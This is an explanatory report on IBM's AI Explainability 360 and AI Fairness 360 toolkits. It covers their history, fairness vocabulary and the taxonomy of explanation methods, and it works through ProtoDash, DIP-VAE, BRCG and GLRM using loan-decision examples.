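# IBM's AI Explainability 360 and AI Fairness 360: what each toolkit offers and how they can be used together

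## What AI Explainability 360 and AI Fairness 360 are

AI Explainability 360 (AIX360) and AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) are free, open-source Python libraries that IBM researchers wrote. AIX360 is a collection of methods for explaining datasets and models. AIF360 is a collection of metrics that measure how differently a dataset or model treats groups of people, together with algorithms that try to reduce the difference. A bank that uses a machine-learning model to decide on loans could turn to AIX360 when an applicant asks why they were refused, and to AIF360 when a regulator or someone inside the bank asks whether the model refuses some groups more often than others.

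Answering one question does not answer the other. The bank may have a clear and accurate reason for every refusal and still refuse young people far more often than older ones. Measuring a gap of ten percentage points between two groups also does not show what in the applications produced it.

### The basic words

A loan application can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The *features* are the facts about the applicant that go into the model. Mahoney, Varshney and Hind (2020) suggest income, education level and occupation for credit scoring in *AI Fairness*. The *label* is the outcome the model has to predict, which in their example is whether the applicant defaults three years later. A *classifier* is a model that sorts cases into a fixed set of labels, such as "will repay" and "will default".

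To build a classifier, the bank runs a learning algorithm on past loans whose outcomes it knows, called the *training data*. The algorithm searches these loans for patterns, and might find that people with a salary above $40,000 and debts below $5,000 repay. To check whether such patterns hold for people the algorithm has not seen, the bank keeps some past loans back as *test data* and compares the model's predictions for them with the actual outcomes. Usually both sets come from a random split of one dataset. This is convenient, but the test set then has the same gaps as the training set, so good accuracy on it is no evidence that the model is accurate for people missing from both.

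IBM's *What is black box AI?* defines a classifier as a *black box* if its users can see its inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. A large neural network is a black box to nearly everyone. A scoring formula that the bank rents from a vendor may be simple but still be a black box to the bank. The difference between these cases matters for AIX360 because some of its methods need only the model's predictions, while others need access to its internals (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019, *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*).

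This report takes its fairness terms from *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018). A *protected attribute*, such as race, gender or religion, divides a population into groups that ought to benefit equally. The *privileged group* is the one that has historically had a systematic advantage, and the *unprivileged group* is the one the user compares with it. The *favourable label* is the outcome that gives a person an advantage, such as getting a loan, getting a job or not being arrested. In a lender's records the label is often repayment, which counts as favourable because the bank lends to people it expects to repay, even though repayment is not itself a benefit.

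AI Fairness 360's introductory tutorial applies these terms to German Credit, a widely used dataset of 1,000 records. Age is the protected attribute, with people aged 25 and over as the privileged group and those under 25 as the unprivileged group. In the training data, the share with the favourable label is 17 percentage points lower in the unprivileged group.

The user chooses all of those settings. Bellamy and colleagues stress that protected attributes depend on the application, and the standard metrics use the groups the user defines. The toolkit's later "bias scan" methods are a partial exception because they search for badly treated subgroups. The tutorial discards the columns on sex and personal status before it begins, so the bank can't learn how women fare from its findings about age.

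Mahoney and colleagues argue that deleting the protected attribute does not avoid the problem, contrary to what many data scientists assume, because other features often carry the same information. Their example is Amazon's free same-day delivery. Amazon chose areas with many Prime subscribers and did not look at race, but in 2016 Bloomberg News found that the service left out predominantly black zip codes to varying degrees in six major US cities.

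### From IBM to the Linux Foundation

AIF360 came first. IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* describes it as a summer project by a team from IBM laboratories in India and the United States. The *aif360* page on the Python package site piwheels dates the first release to 14 September 2018. The toolkit had nine algorithms for reducing bias and, by Bellamy and colleagues' count, 71 metrics. Open-source fairness libraries already existed, but most could only detect bias, and the licence of one, Aequitas, prohibited commercial use. IBM wanted to combine detection and mitigation in a form that companies could use. Most of the algorithms came from the wider research community, and IBM's launch post lists only one paper by the team among the sources.

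AIX360 followed in August 2019 with eight explanation methods from IBM Research, according to RTInsights' *IBM Aims to Explain AI with New Toolkit*. Saška Mojsilović, who led IBM's work on responsible AI, told VentureBeat that IBM aimed to increase trust in AI and help businesses that must comply with regulations. RTInsights also reported that IBM had designed AIX360 to work with AIF360. However, some AIX360 methods now need an older version of Python than AIF360 supports.

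In 2020 IBM donated both toolkits to the LF AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation's body for artificial intelligence. Moore, Raghavan and Mojsilovic, writing for IBM, report that a committee of the foundation voted on 18 June to host them. LF AI & Data's *3 Trusted AI Toolkits Join LF AI as Newest Incubation Projects* (2020) announced the completed transfer on 22 September. The third toolkit in that title is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which defends models against deliberate attacks. Incubation is the foundation's entry stage for projects, and AIF360 was still in it in late 2025, according to its LF AI project page.

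The move put the code under neutral governance, but IBM staff had done much of the work. Ecosyste.ms' repository profile, *aif360*, attributes 160 of AIF360's 358 recorded changes to Samuel Hoffman, a member of the original IBM team.

Both collections have grown since their launch. AIF360 had 11 mitigation algorithms by the time of the donation. The AI Fairness 360 README now lists 15, but omits a re-ranking method that Trusted-AI's *AIF360 v0.6.0 Release Notes* (2024) announced in February 2024. (The foundation keeps the code on GitHub under the name Trusted-AI.) Version 0.6.1 followed on 8 April 2024. Trusted-AI's *AIF360 v0.6.1 Release Notes* (2024) present FACTS, which detects bias against subgroups, as the main addition.

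Version 0.2.0 of AIX360 added LIME and SHAP, two popular techniques from outside IBM for explaining single predictions, bringing the toolkit from eight methods to ten. Trusted-AI's *AI Explainability Toolkit v0.3.0* added more methods, including three for time series, and PyPI's *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0* lists 19 in total. Safety CLI, a security firm's package database, dates version 0.3.0 to 31 July 2023.

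Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2022), in *AI Explainability 360*, promised a version 0.2.2 by December 2021 with four new algorithms from outside research groups. The release notes go straight from 0.2.1 to 0.3.0, and none of the four is on the toolkit's current list of algorithms.

The latest versions on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, were still AIF360 0.6.1 in October 2026 and AIX360 0.3.0 in May 2026. Development has nearly stopped. Ecosyste.ms counted two changes to AIF360's code in a year, and Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/AIF360* showed 210 open issues in December 2025. People still use AIF360, with about 21,600 downloads a month by Ecosyste.ms' count. Ecosyste.ms' *aix360* showed 873 a month for AIX360 in the spring of 2024. The dates differ and automated systems inflate download figures, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that AIF360 has many more users. Anyone who adopts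 either toolkit today gets a stable set of methods but should expect to do some of the maintenance themselves.

### The data and models they suit

Both toolkits predate the boom in large language models and are best suited to tables with one row per person and one column per feature. Bellamy and colleagues built AIF360 around this kind of data, and its central data type holds one label per person, either favourable or unfavourable. They tested the toolkit on three conventional kinds of classifier: logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. Images or free text would need a new data type. One of the three launch tutorials used photographs of faces, but the other two, on credit scoring and medical spending, are more typical.

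Even for tabular data, AIF360 has a narrow intended use. Mahoney and colleagues, two of whom helped build the toolkit, write that people should use it "in only a very limited setting". They mean allocation or risk assessment problems in which the protected attributes are well defined and some statistical notion of equal treatment makes sense. A loan decision fits this description well, but a chatbot that is ruder to some customers than to others does not, because its output has no favourable label to count.

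AIX360 supports more types of data, including tables, text, images and time series, though not every method handles all of them. Two of the original eight methods are mainly for images. One explains how a model classifies a complex image by referring to attributes that a person would recognise, and the other looks for meaningful high-level features in a set of images. One of the newer methods compares sentences, and the time-series methods suit forecasts from data such as sensor readings. Nearly all the methods produce what Arya and colleagues call *static* explanations, meaning that the user gets one answer and cannot ask a follow-up question. IBM has since built a separate toolkit for language models.

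### Who the explanations are for

In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya and colleagues argue that researchers have struggled to define a good explanation partly because different people need different ones, and they use a bank as an example.

The model recommends approving a loan for a customer, Alice, and the loan officer wants to check that the recommendation is sound. One method could show the officer earlier applicants who resembled Alice and also got their loans. If past officers wrote down reasons for their decisions, another method can learn from those notes and give the officer a reason in similar terms.

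Bob, whose application failed, wants to know what in his own profile led to the refusal and what he could change before he applies again, so his explanation has to be about his features rather than other people. A bank executive cares little about individual cases and wants some assurance that the model's recommendations are reasonable in most cases. For the executive, the paper suggests a *surrogate model*, a simple, readable model that approximates the complex one.

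A regulator and a developer appear more briefly. The regulator needs to understand the system as a whole to judge whether it complies with the law, and the developer wants to find where the model's predictions are less confident in order to improve it. The AI Explainability 360 credit-approval tutorial replaces the executive with a data scientist, who has to evaluate the model before the bank uses it and is given models made of readable rules. Arya and colleagues describe Alice's loan officer and Bob as if they were picking methods for themselves, but concede that a data scientist would more commonly choose for them. How useful Bob's explanation is then depends on how well the data scientist has guessed what he wants to know. The choice of method also depends on whether the data or the model needs explaining, and the whole toolkit is organised around that division.

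Alice and Bob are fictional, but IBM has also described some real users. In their 2022 paper, Arya and colleagues report on a financial institution whose data science team had four questions about its models: which features matter most in general, which features drove a particular decision, what small change to the input would alter that decision, and whether similar inputs get the same decision. AIX360 had at least one method for each question, but the paper adds that the toolkit had inspired some of them, which weakens this as evidence of good coverage. A large group from a major financial regulator also approached IBM while considering how to update the regulator's rules on explainability, which the group thought often kept lenders from using more accurate models.

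AIF360's designers divided their audience differently, by programming knowledge. Business users get a web demonstration that needs no code, new developers get tutorials and advice on choosing an algorithm, and advanced developers can go straight to the documentation. In the first mock-ups of the demonstration, visitors had to pick a dataset, one or two protected attributes and one metric from a list of up to five. Bellamy and colleagues found that this overwhelmed even people who knew AI, who were not yet equipped to make those choices, so they reduced the first step to picking one of three datasets. Bob, who was refused a loan, is not part of this audience. A group metric could show him that people under 25 get fewer loans than older people, but not whether his age contributed to his refusal.

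## Explaining the data and explaining the model

A *data explanation* describes a dataset without using any model's predictions. In the loan example, it might be a short list of typical past borrowers, which the bank could draw up before training a model. A *model explanation* describes how a model reaches its outputs, either for one case or in general. It might list the features that led the bank's trained model to reject Bob's application.

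An explanation of the data and an explanation of the model cannot replace each other. The loan records may contain a strong pattern that the model ignores, and the model may rely on a feature that has little to do with repayment. A bank that wants to know why young applicants fare badly may need both explanations, because the cause could lie in the records or in what the model learned from them.

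### The decision tree

Arya and colleagues arranged explanation methods as a decision tree. The user answers a question at each fork and ends at a group of suitable methods. They intended the tree to cover the wider research literature as well as AIX360, but they do not claim it is complete.

The first split is between static explanations and interactive ones, which let the user ask for more detail or a different kind of answer. Static explanations are then split into explanations of the data and explanations of the model.

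For explanations of the data, the only remaining question is whether to use samples, distributions or features. Samples are actual records from the dataset. Features here are higher-level properties that a method finds in the records, such as the size of a mole in a photograph.

Explanations of the model have more subdivisions than explanations of the data. A *local* explanation covers a single prediction, and a *global* one covers the behaviour of the whole model. Both kinds can be direct or post-hoc. A *directly interpretable* model, such as a small decision tree, is simple enough for most people to read. A *post-hoc* explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. For single predictions, the direct option is a *self-explaining* model, which gives a reason with each prediction but may be unreadable as a whole.

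Local post-hoc explanations use either samples or features, while global ones use either a surrogate model or a visualisation, which may show only part of the original model.

Alice's loan officer, who wants to see similar applicants, would follow the branches static, model, local, post-hoc and samples. Bob would follow the same path until the last fork, where he needs features. The bank executive would take the global branch, then post-hoc because the bank already uses a model, and then surrogate.

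The table lists every end point of the tree. The second column follows the version that Ronny Luss of the IBM team presented in November 2019. The third column adds the later methods on PyPI's list for version 0.3.0, sorted by the kind of explanation they give.

| End point | Methods in 2019 | Added by version 0.3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive | none | none |
| Data, samples | ProtoDash | none |
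| Data, distributions | none | none |
| Data, features | DIP-VAE | none |
| Model, local, self-explaining | TED | Order Constraints in Optimal Transport |
| Model, local, post-hoc, samples | ProtoDash | exemplar-based contrastive method |
| Model, local, post-hoc, features | CEM, CEM-MAF | LIME, SHAP, Grouped Conditional Expectation, three time-series methods |
| Model, global, direct | BRCG, GLRM | Interpretable Model Differencing, CoFrNets, Ripper |
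| Model, global, post-hoc, surrogate | ProfWeight | none |
| Model, global, post-hoc, visualisation | none | none |

All the forks concern the form of the explanation, so a user who wants to know whether a model is unfair to young people must first work out which form would show it.

### How the code groups the same methods

In AIX360's code, by contrast, the *base classes* (templates from which related pieces of code inherit common functions) follow the stages of building a model. The stage determines what the user needs to have available.

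The `DIExplainer` class, which includes ProtoDash and DIP-VAE, needs only a dataset. `DISExplainer` needs labelled data and trains a new model on it. This class includes the rule learners BRCG and GLRM, as well as TED, which learns from reasons people have written down. The remaining classes need a trained model, and the code divides them into *black-box* explainers, which generally use only the model's predictions, and *white-box* explainers, which also use its internals. Arya and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP fitted into this structure easily.

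The tree doesn't separate black-box from white-box methods, which can mislead a user. In 2019, Bob's path led to the contrastive method CEM, a white-box explainer that needs access to the model's internals. A bank that rents its scoring model from a vendor cannot provide that access, so it would have to use LIME or SHAP, which Arya and colleagues class as black-box.

The tree and the code also classify some methods differently. ProtoDash appears at two end points of the tree but has a single class in the code, under data explainers. TED is a local method in the tree, but the code groups it with the global rule learners because it also trains on labelled data. The code has no equivalent of the tree's split between static and interactive.

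Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "directly interpretable". `DIExplainer` stands for "directly interpretable unsupervised explainer", yet DIP-VAE, which belongs to this class, is a neural network that people can't interpret by reading it. Arya and colleagues explain in a footnote that the code is older than the tree, and that in the code "directly interpretable" means only that the method uses no surrogate. A newer method, CoFrNets, seems to be misfiled. AIX360's documentation page *Directly Interpretable Unsupervised Explainers* includes it among the data explainers, whereas PyPI lists it with the readable models. PyPI's placement makes more sense, since the function explains a CoFrNet model that the user supplies.

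### ProtoDash: a dataset in a few records

In IBM's 2019 comparison with eight other open-source toolkits, only AIX360 offered data explanations. It had two methods for this, and ProtoDash is the one that suits a table of loan applicants. ProtoDash picks a small number of records, called *prototypes*, to represent the whole dataset and gives each one a weight.

The method needs a measure of how alike two records are, which is known as a *kernel*. The Gaussian kernel is a common choice:

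k(x, y) = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ controls how fast it falls.

Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, use the kernel to calculate the distance between a dataset and a weighted set of prototypes. This distance is the *maximum mean discrepancy*. Its square has three parts: the average similarity between all pairs of records in the dataset, minus twice the weighted similarity between the prototypes and the dataset, plus the weighted similarity of the prototypes to one another. The choice of prototypes does not affect the first part, so it can be dropped. Making the rest as small as possible is the same as making this as large as possible:

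l(w) = w·μ − ½ w·K·w

Here w is the list of weights, μ lists each candidate record's average similarity to the dataset, and K is the table of similarities between candidates. The first term is large when the records with large weights resemble many others. The second term grows when the prototypes resemble each other, so a set of ten nearly identical borrowers scores badly.

No weight may be negative, which makes the result easier to read because each weight shows how much a prototype counts towards the summary.

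Trying every possible set is out of the question. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten records from 1,000. ProtoDash builds its set one record at a time instead:

1. Give every remaining candidate the score μ − K·w, which is its average similarity to the dataset minus the part that the chosen prototypes already cover.
2. Add the candidate with the highest score.
3. Recalculate the weights of all the chosen prototypes.
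4. Repeat until the set reaches the size the user wants, or until another record would improve l(w) too little.

Suppose a dataset holds four applicants, who have made 1, 2, 3 and 9 late payments, and σ is 1. Two applicants whose numbers of late payments differ by 1 have a similarity of 0.607. With a difference of 2 the similarity is 0.135, and with a difference of 6 or more it is practically 0.

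| Late payments | Score at the start | Score after the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.435 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.553 | chosen |
| 3 | 0.435 | 0.100 |
| 9 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

ProtoDash first chooses the applicant with 2 late payments, with a weight of 0.553. The scores of that applicant's neighbours then fall sharply, because the applicant already represents them. The applicant with 9 late payments, who had the lowest score at the start, now has the highest, so ProtoDash chooses that applicant second, with a weight of 0.250. The squared distance to the full dataset falls from 0.419 with no prototypes to 0.112 with one and 0.050 with two.

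The weights are 69% and 31% when rescaled to add up to 100%, but the first prototype represents three out of four applicants. A weight is therefore only a rough guide to how many people a prototype represents.

The result also depends on the kernel. With σ at 10, the applicants with 2 and 9 late payments would have a similarity of 0.78, and ProtoDash would treat all four people as very similar. Gurumoorthy and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel throughout and set its width by cross-validation, testing several values on held-back data. The default kernel in AIX360 is labelled only "other", so a user who wants to follow the paper has to select the Gaussian one.

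Because ProtoDash never revisits a choice, it can miss the best set. Gurumoorthy and colleagues prove that its result reaches at least this fraction of the best possible value:

1 − exp(−3cγ / 4C)

The numbers c and C describe how sharply the objective curves, and come from the smallest and largest eigenvalues of K for small sets of records. γ measures how the gains from adding records singly compare with the gain from adding them together. If two candidates are nearly identical, c is close to 0 and so is the guaranteed fraction. Loan records may well contain near-duplicates, so the bound could guarantee almost nothing for them. In experiments, however, ProtoDash did about as well as ProtoGreedy, a slower version that works out the full benefit of every candidate before choosing one.

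### What the ProtoDash experiments found

The largest test used a retailer's records of about 80 million online customers, of whom some 2 million belonged to its loyalty scheme. The researchers trained a model on data from 2016 and used it to predict what 9,878 regular customers had spent in 2015, the year before they joined the scheme. The training data contained all the loyalty customers and about 1.5 million regular customers, whom ProtoDash had picked as the group that best represented the loyalty customers. This model made smaller errors than models trained on customers picked by rival methods or a model trained on everyone.

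The researchers also showed the retailer's experts the 100 prototypes with the largest weights. The experts said that 83 of these customers joined the loyalty scheme in 2017. However, the prototypes as a group also visited the site far more often than most regular customers, so a simple ranking by number of visits might have found many of the same people.

A second test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. ProtoDash chose 200 prototypes from 1,500 images to represent a larger target set, and a simple classifier then labelled each target image by its nearest prototype. When all ten digits were equally common in the target set, ProtoDash did slightly worse than K-medoids, an established method for choosing central examples. As the researchers increased the share of one digit in the target set, ProtoDash did much better than K-medoids. Much of this advantage came from the design of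 the test, because ProtoDash used the target set to choose its prototypes, while K-medoids chose the same images whatever the target was. The test does confirm that ProtoDash can pick records from one dataset to represent another, which is also useful for comparing a dataset with a reference population.

The third test is less convincing. The researchers took 40 health questionnaires from the US Centers for Disease Control and ranked them by how well each one's prototypes represented the others. Their top ten overlapped more with a public-health expert's list than the rival methods' top tens did. They also found that the early childhood questionnaire best represented the income one, and took this to mean that early childhood affects income. They cite a study of social mobility in support, but similarity between two sets of answers cannot show that one thing causes another.

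*An In-Depth Analysis of Data Reduction Methods for Sustainable Deep Learning* (2024) uses ProtoDash to save computation, applying it to each class separately to produce a smaller training set. A bank could likewise summarise repaid and defaulted loans separately, because a single summary of all loans might not include a prototype for a small group of defaulters.

### DIP-VAE: features that a network finds in images

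DIP-VAE, short for Disentangled Inferred Prior Variational Autoencoder, is a method for finding high-level features in a set of images. An *autoencoder* consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, the *latent features*, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the image from them. In a *variational* autoencoder, the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each latent feature, and the decoder works from a value drawn at random using that mean and spread.

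Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which rises as the rebuilt images get closer to the originals and falls as the distribution of an image's latent features moves away from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

Nothing so far ensures that a person could interpret any single latent feature. One number might mix an object's size with its position. In *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) wanted the features to be *disentangled*, meaning that the factors behind the images, such as size and position, show up in separate latent features, so that changing one factor alters very few of the numbers.

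Their method adds a penalty based on *covariance*, which measures whether two features tend to rise and fall together. Across the whole dataset, the covariance between any two latent features should be 0, and the variance of each feature should be 1. Training therefore maximises:

ELBO − λ₁ × (sum of squared covariances) − λ₂ × (sum of squared differences between each variance and 1)

The user sets λ₁ and λ₂, which control the strength of the two penalties. Without the second penalty, the network could reduce the covariances by shrinking all the features.

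DIP-VAE has two versions. Version I applies the penalties to the encoder's means, and version II also includes the spread around those means. Version I keeps every latent feature active, so it may split one real factor across several features when there are more features than factors. Version II is the better choice in that case.

An earlier method, β-VAE, increases the weight on the bell-curve part of the ELBO. This pulls every image's latent features towards the same values, so they carry less information and the rebuilt images become blurred. DIP-VAE applies its extra penalty to the latent features of the dataset as a whole, so the features of individual images can differ more.

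A covariance of 0 is a weaker condition than independence, since it rules out only linear relationships. The researchers considered stricter measures but found them harder to optimise. They also point out that some real factors are correlated. In photographs of celebrities, for instance, women rarely have beards, and it is not clear what separating gender and facial hair would mean.

To compare methods, Kumar and colleagues devised the Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP) score. For each known factor, they measured how well each latent feature predicts it alone, then took the gap between the best and second-best features. The score is the average of these gaps. A high score means that each factor is captured mainly by a single latent feature.

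The researchers tested DIP-VAE on computer-generated shapes that varied in form, size, rotation and position. An ordinary VAE had a SAP score of 0.04, compared with 0.19 for DIP-VAE version I and 0.53 for version II. The best β-VAE scored slightly higher, at 0.55, but its reconstruction error was over 40% larger than version II's, and its shapes looked like blurry blobs. On about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, version I nearly matched the best β-VAE's SAP score and had a lower reconstruction error (0.090 versus 0.157).

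An older score had ranked version I above β-VAE on the shapes. But when the researchers varied one latent feature at a time and looked at the images, they saw that β-VAE had separated the factors better. They proposed SAP partly for this reason. SAP ranked β-VAE, a rival to their own method, first on that dataset, which makes their comparison more credible.

SAP works only when someone already knows the true factors. Users of AIX360 usually do not, so they have to judge by eye. The explainer changes one latent feature of an image and returns the result, and the user decides what the change means.

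An AIX360 tutorial applies DIP-VAE to 10,000 images of skin lesions. Dermatologists look for asymmetry, border, colour and diameter, and its writers hoped that DIP-VAE would find similar concepts without being told about them. They matched two of the ten latent features to diameter, three to border, one to asymmetry and none to colour, and left four unnamed. The result is only partly disentangled under the original paper's definition, because diameter and border are each spread over more than one feature.

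The tutorial then trains a classifier to diagnose the lesions from these ten numbers alone. It was right about 70% of the time, compared with about 88% for the best entry in a public competition on similar data, and it never predicted two of the seven diagnoses. The latent features clearly hold some medical information, but a hospital that relied on them alone would make many more mistakes in exchange for readability.

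### Where data and model explanations overlap

Several AIX360 methods can explain either data or a model, depending on the input. ProtoDash is the clearest example, and PyPI lists it under both headings. Its function takes a dataset X to explain and a dataset Y to choose prototypes from. If the bank supplies its loan records for both, it gets a summary of the data. If X contains only Alice's record and Y contains the applicants whom the model approved, the bank gets an explanation of her approval.

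With only Alice in X, the list μ is simply each candidate's similarity to her, so the first prototype is the approved applicant who resembles her most. AIX360 can then score each feature by how closely the two people match:

exp(−|difference| / standard deviation)

A score near 1 tells the loan officer that Alice and the prototype are almost the same on that feature.

This counts as a model explanation because it uses the model's approvals, but it reveals little about how the model works. If one model relied on income and another on postcode, but both approved the same people, ProtoDash would return the same prototypes for both. The loan officer learns that the model has approved people like Alice, but not which features it used.

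If the bank trains the rule learner BRCG on actual repayments, the rules summarise a pattern in the records. The rules are also a model, which is why BRCG is on the model side of the tree. They don't describe the neural network that the bank may already be using. But Arya and colleagues point out that the bank can also train BRCG on the network's predictions. The rules then become a surrogate for the network and describe it to the extent that they agree with it.

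Both uses call the same function on the same applicants, with only the column of labels changed, and the printed rules look alike. If young people in the records repay as often as everyone else but the network refuses them anyway, rules trained on repayments would be unlikely to include age, while rules trained on the network's outputs might well include it. Someone who confused the two could wrongly conclude that the network does not penalize young applicants, so the bank should always record which labels it used.

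The skin-lesion tutorial also switches from explaining the data to explaining the model. It averages the images' latent features for each disease twice, grouping the images once by true diagnosis and once by the classifier's prediction. The first average shows what images of a disease have in common, and the second shows what the classifier associates with that disease.

The Nearest Neighbor Contrastive Explainer, one of the newer methods, normally finds the most similar record that received a different prediction, which makes it a local post-hoc method. According to the release notes that Safety CLI reproduces, it can also run without a model and use the true labels. For a borrower who defaulted, it would then find the most similar borrower who repaid. The tree has no place for this kind of data explanation for a single person, because it offers a choice between local and global only for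 model explanations.

### The empty branches

In 2019 three end points of the tree had no method: interactive explanation, data distributions and global visualisation. Arya and colleagues marked them with question marks and invited outside researchers to fill them. They noted that there were already many visualisation methods but much less work on the other two. All three were still empty in the version they presented in April 2021, and no method on PyPI's list for version 0.3.0 fills them.

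AIX360 has no method that fully provides global visualisation, but two come close. The rule learner GLRM can plot how individual features affect its predictions across their whole range, but only for models that GLRM has trained. Grouped Conditional Expectation, added in version 0.3.0, works with any model and plots how the output changes as one or two features vary, but it is a local method because it explains one person at a time. A user could average these curves over many people to get a *partial dependence plot*, a standard way to show a model's overall behaviour and one of the methods the tree's designers had in mind for the empty place.

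The missing branch for distributions matters less in practice, because ordinary statistical software can draw a histogram of incomes or count the applicants in each age group. AIF360 can also describe some features of a distribution without any model. For example, it calculates the gap of 17 percentage points in the distribution of labels between younger and older people in the German Credit data.

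Interactive explanation has made the most progress, though outside AIX360. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) describes several systems that let people ask about a model in ordinary language. One of them, TalkToModel, matches each question to a suitable analysis. Xuan and colleagues built a similar chatbot. A language model interprets the question and chooses from a fixed set of explanation methods, and the software runs that method on the actual model, so the chatbot has less room to invent an answer. Their data came from home-equity credit applications, which AIX360's credit tutorial also uses.

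Initial interviews with nine people showed that follow-up questions did not reliably clear up misunderstandings. Participants usually understood what an explanation showed, but when they wanted information it did not contain, they often guessed without noticing. Some inferred how important a feature was from the shape of a curve showing the effect of changing it. Neither a dashboard with extra explanations nor the chatbot consistently corrected such mistakes.

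The researchers then changed the chatbot so that it first told users why the explanation could not support their conclusion, then offered a more suitable one. In an online study with 316 participants, this version made people significantly better at recognising what they could not conclude from an explanation. Bob could make the same kind of mistake with a static explanation from AIX360, and the toolkit would not alert him.

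## Rule-based models and simple approximations of complex ones

Most of AIX360's global methods train a readable model that the bank can use directly to make decisions. ProfWeight instead uses an existing complex model to help build a simpler one. TED explains individual predictions, but the bank has to plan for it before training, as it does for a readable model.

### Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation

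Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation (BRCG) produces a short list of rules and predicts the favourable label for anyone who satisfies at least one of them. To satisfy a rule, or *clause*, a person must meet all its conditions. For example, a loan model might approve people who have "debt of at most 40% of their credit limit AND no late payment in the last year" OR "an income above $80,000". Logicians call this form *disjunctive normal form*, or an OR of ANDs.

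BRCG accepts only yes-or-no features, so the user first has to *binarise* the data. In *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018) turned each category into two conditions, such as "is a teacher" and "is not a teacher". For each numerical feature, they took the nine values that split the data into ten equal parts and made an "at most" and an "above" condition from each, so a rule can divide incomes only at those values.

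The version in AIX360 looks for the set of clauses that makes this total as small as possible:

missed positives / n + false matches / n + sum over clauses of (λ₀ + λ₁ × number of conditions)

Here n is the number of people in the training data. A missed positive is someone with the favourable label who satisfies no clause. A false match is a clause that someone with the unfavourable label satisfies, so a defaulter who satisfies two clauses counts twice. The last part penalizes complexity, with weights that the user sets. If n is 1,000 and both weights are 0.001, a clause with three conditions adds 0.004, as much as four errors. The original version caps complexity instead of penalizing it.

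Trying every clause is impossible, because 100 yes-or-no features allow about 10³⁰ of them. *Column generation* gets round this by proposing clauses only as they become useful:

1. Start with a few clauses and solve an easier problem, in which the model may use a fraction of a clause.
2. Use the solution to put a price on each person with the favourable label. The price ranges from 0 for someone the clauses more than cover to 1/n for someone they fail to cover.
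3. Search for a new clause whose false matches (divided by n) and complexity charge add up to less than the prices of the people it would rightly cover.
4. Add that clause and go back to step 1. When the search finds no more, choose the final rules from the clauses collected so far, this time without fractions.

Suppose a clause with three conditions would cover 30 good borrowers whom the current rules miss, but also 10 defaulters. BRCG adds the clause because the gain of 0.030 from the good borrowers exceeds the penalties of 0.010 for the defaulters and 0.004 for complexity.

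Dash and colleagues used CPLEX for steps 3 and 4. CPLEX is a commercial *integer-programming* solver, which handles problems with whole-number choices. If the solver runs to completion, it can prove that no useful clause is left. It also gives a bound on how far the chosen rules are from the best possible set for the training data. Arya and colleagues considered the need for a solver a major barrier to adoption, so they wrote a "light" version for AIX360 that uses *beam search*. Beam search starts with single conditions, keeps the most promising ones (five by default), adds another condition to each, and repeats.

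Beam search can drop a condition that looks weak alone but would have worked well in combination, so a better clause may exist even when the search finds none. BRCG-light therefore gives users a set of rules but no measure of how much better the rules could have been.

This loss matters less for large datasets. Dash and colleagues could run the full method only on small ones, with up to a couple of thousand records and a few hundred yes-or-no features. For larger ones they used time limits and random samples, so they lost the guarantee too. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) also uses a time limit, without proof of optimality. On 15 public datasets, Arya and colleagues found that BRCG-light balanced accuracy and simplicity less well on average than the solver version, but better than three earlier methods.

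### Two rules for credit risk

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main US credit score, ran a contest in explainable machine learning. It supplied records of about 10,000 applicants for home equity credit lines, and entrants had to predict who would repay satisfactorily and explain their predictions. IBM's researchers entered a BRCG model with two rules, which Hind, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *TED*, give in full. The model predicts repayment for an applicant with either:

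- at least 23 satisfactory credit agreements, an external risk estimate of at least 70, and revolving debt (such as credit cards) of at most 63% of the limit; or
- at most 22 satisfactory agreements, a risk estimate of at least 76, and revolving debt of at most 78% of the limit.

Arya and colleagues (2022) report that this model was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. The entry won first place in an evaluation where data scientists who knew the field had to work out the model's predictions from the explanations. Their accuracy made up 70% of the score and their speed 30%.

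This account comes from the developers, and FICO did not disclose the scores. The evaluation also suited a model with two short rules, because anyone can apply them quickly. It did not test whether the explanations would help a rejected applicant.

One of the three features, the external risk estimate, is itself similar to a credit score, so an applicant who fails because of an estimate of 68 still doesn't know what lowered it. Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, removed the feature because it made explanations more opaque. BRCG then found two rules, one with four conditions and one with two, covering factors such as debt, missed payments and recent credit inquiries. With rounded thresholds, the rules were right 71% of the time. The researchers had learned them from the whole dataset, so the figure may be slightly too high, but the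 external risk estimate seems to have added little accuracy.

### Generalized Linear Rule Models

BRCG answers only yes or no. A bank that wants a probability can use Generalized Linear Rule Models (GLRM). Wei, Dash and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Linear Rule Models*, gave every rule a weight and added up the weights of the rules that a person satisfies:

η = β₀ + β₁A₁ + β₂A₂ + …

Each A is 1 if the person satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. For a yes-or-no outcome, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−η)). For an amount, such as yearly medical spending, η is the prediction itself.

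Suppose β₀ is 0.5, a rule for low debt adds 0.8, and a rule for people with both a recent late payment and a short credit history subtracts 1.5. Someone who meets only the first rule has a total of 1.3 and a 79% chance of repaying. Someone who meets both rules has a total of −0.2 and a 45% chance.

GLRM also finds its rules by column generation. It starts with all single-condition rules and recalculates every weight in each round, so an early rule's weight can fall to zero, which removes the rule. A penalty on the weights, heavier for longer rules, keeps the list short.

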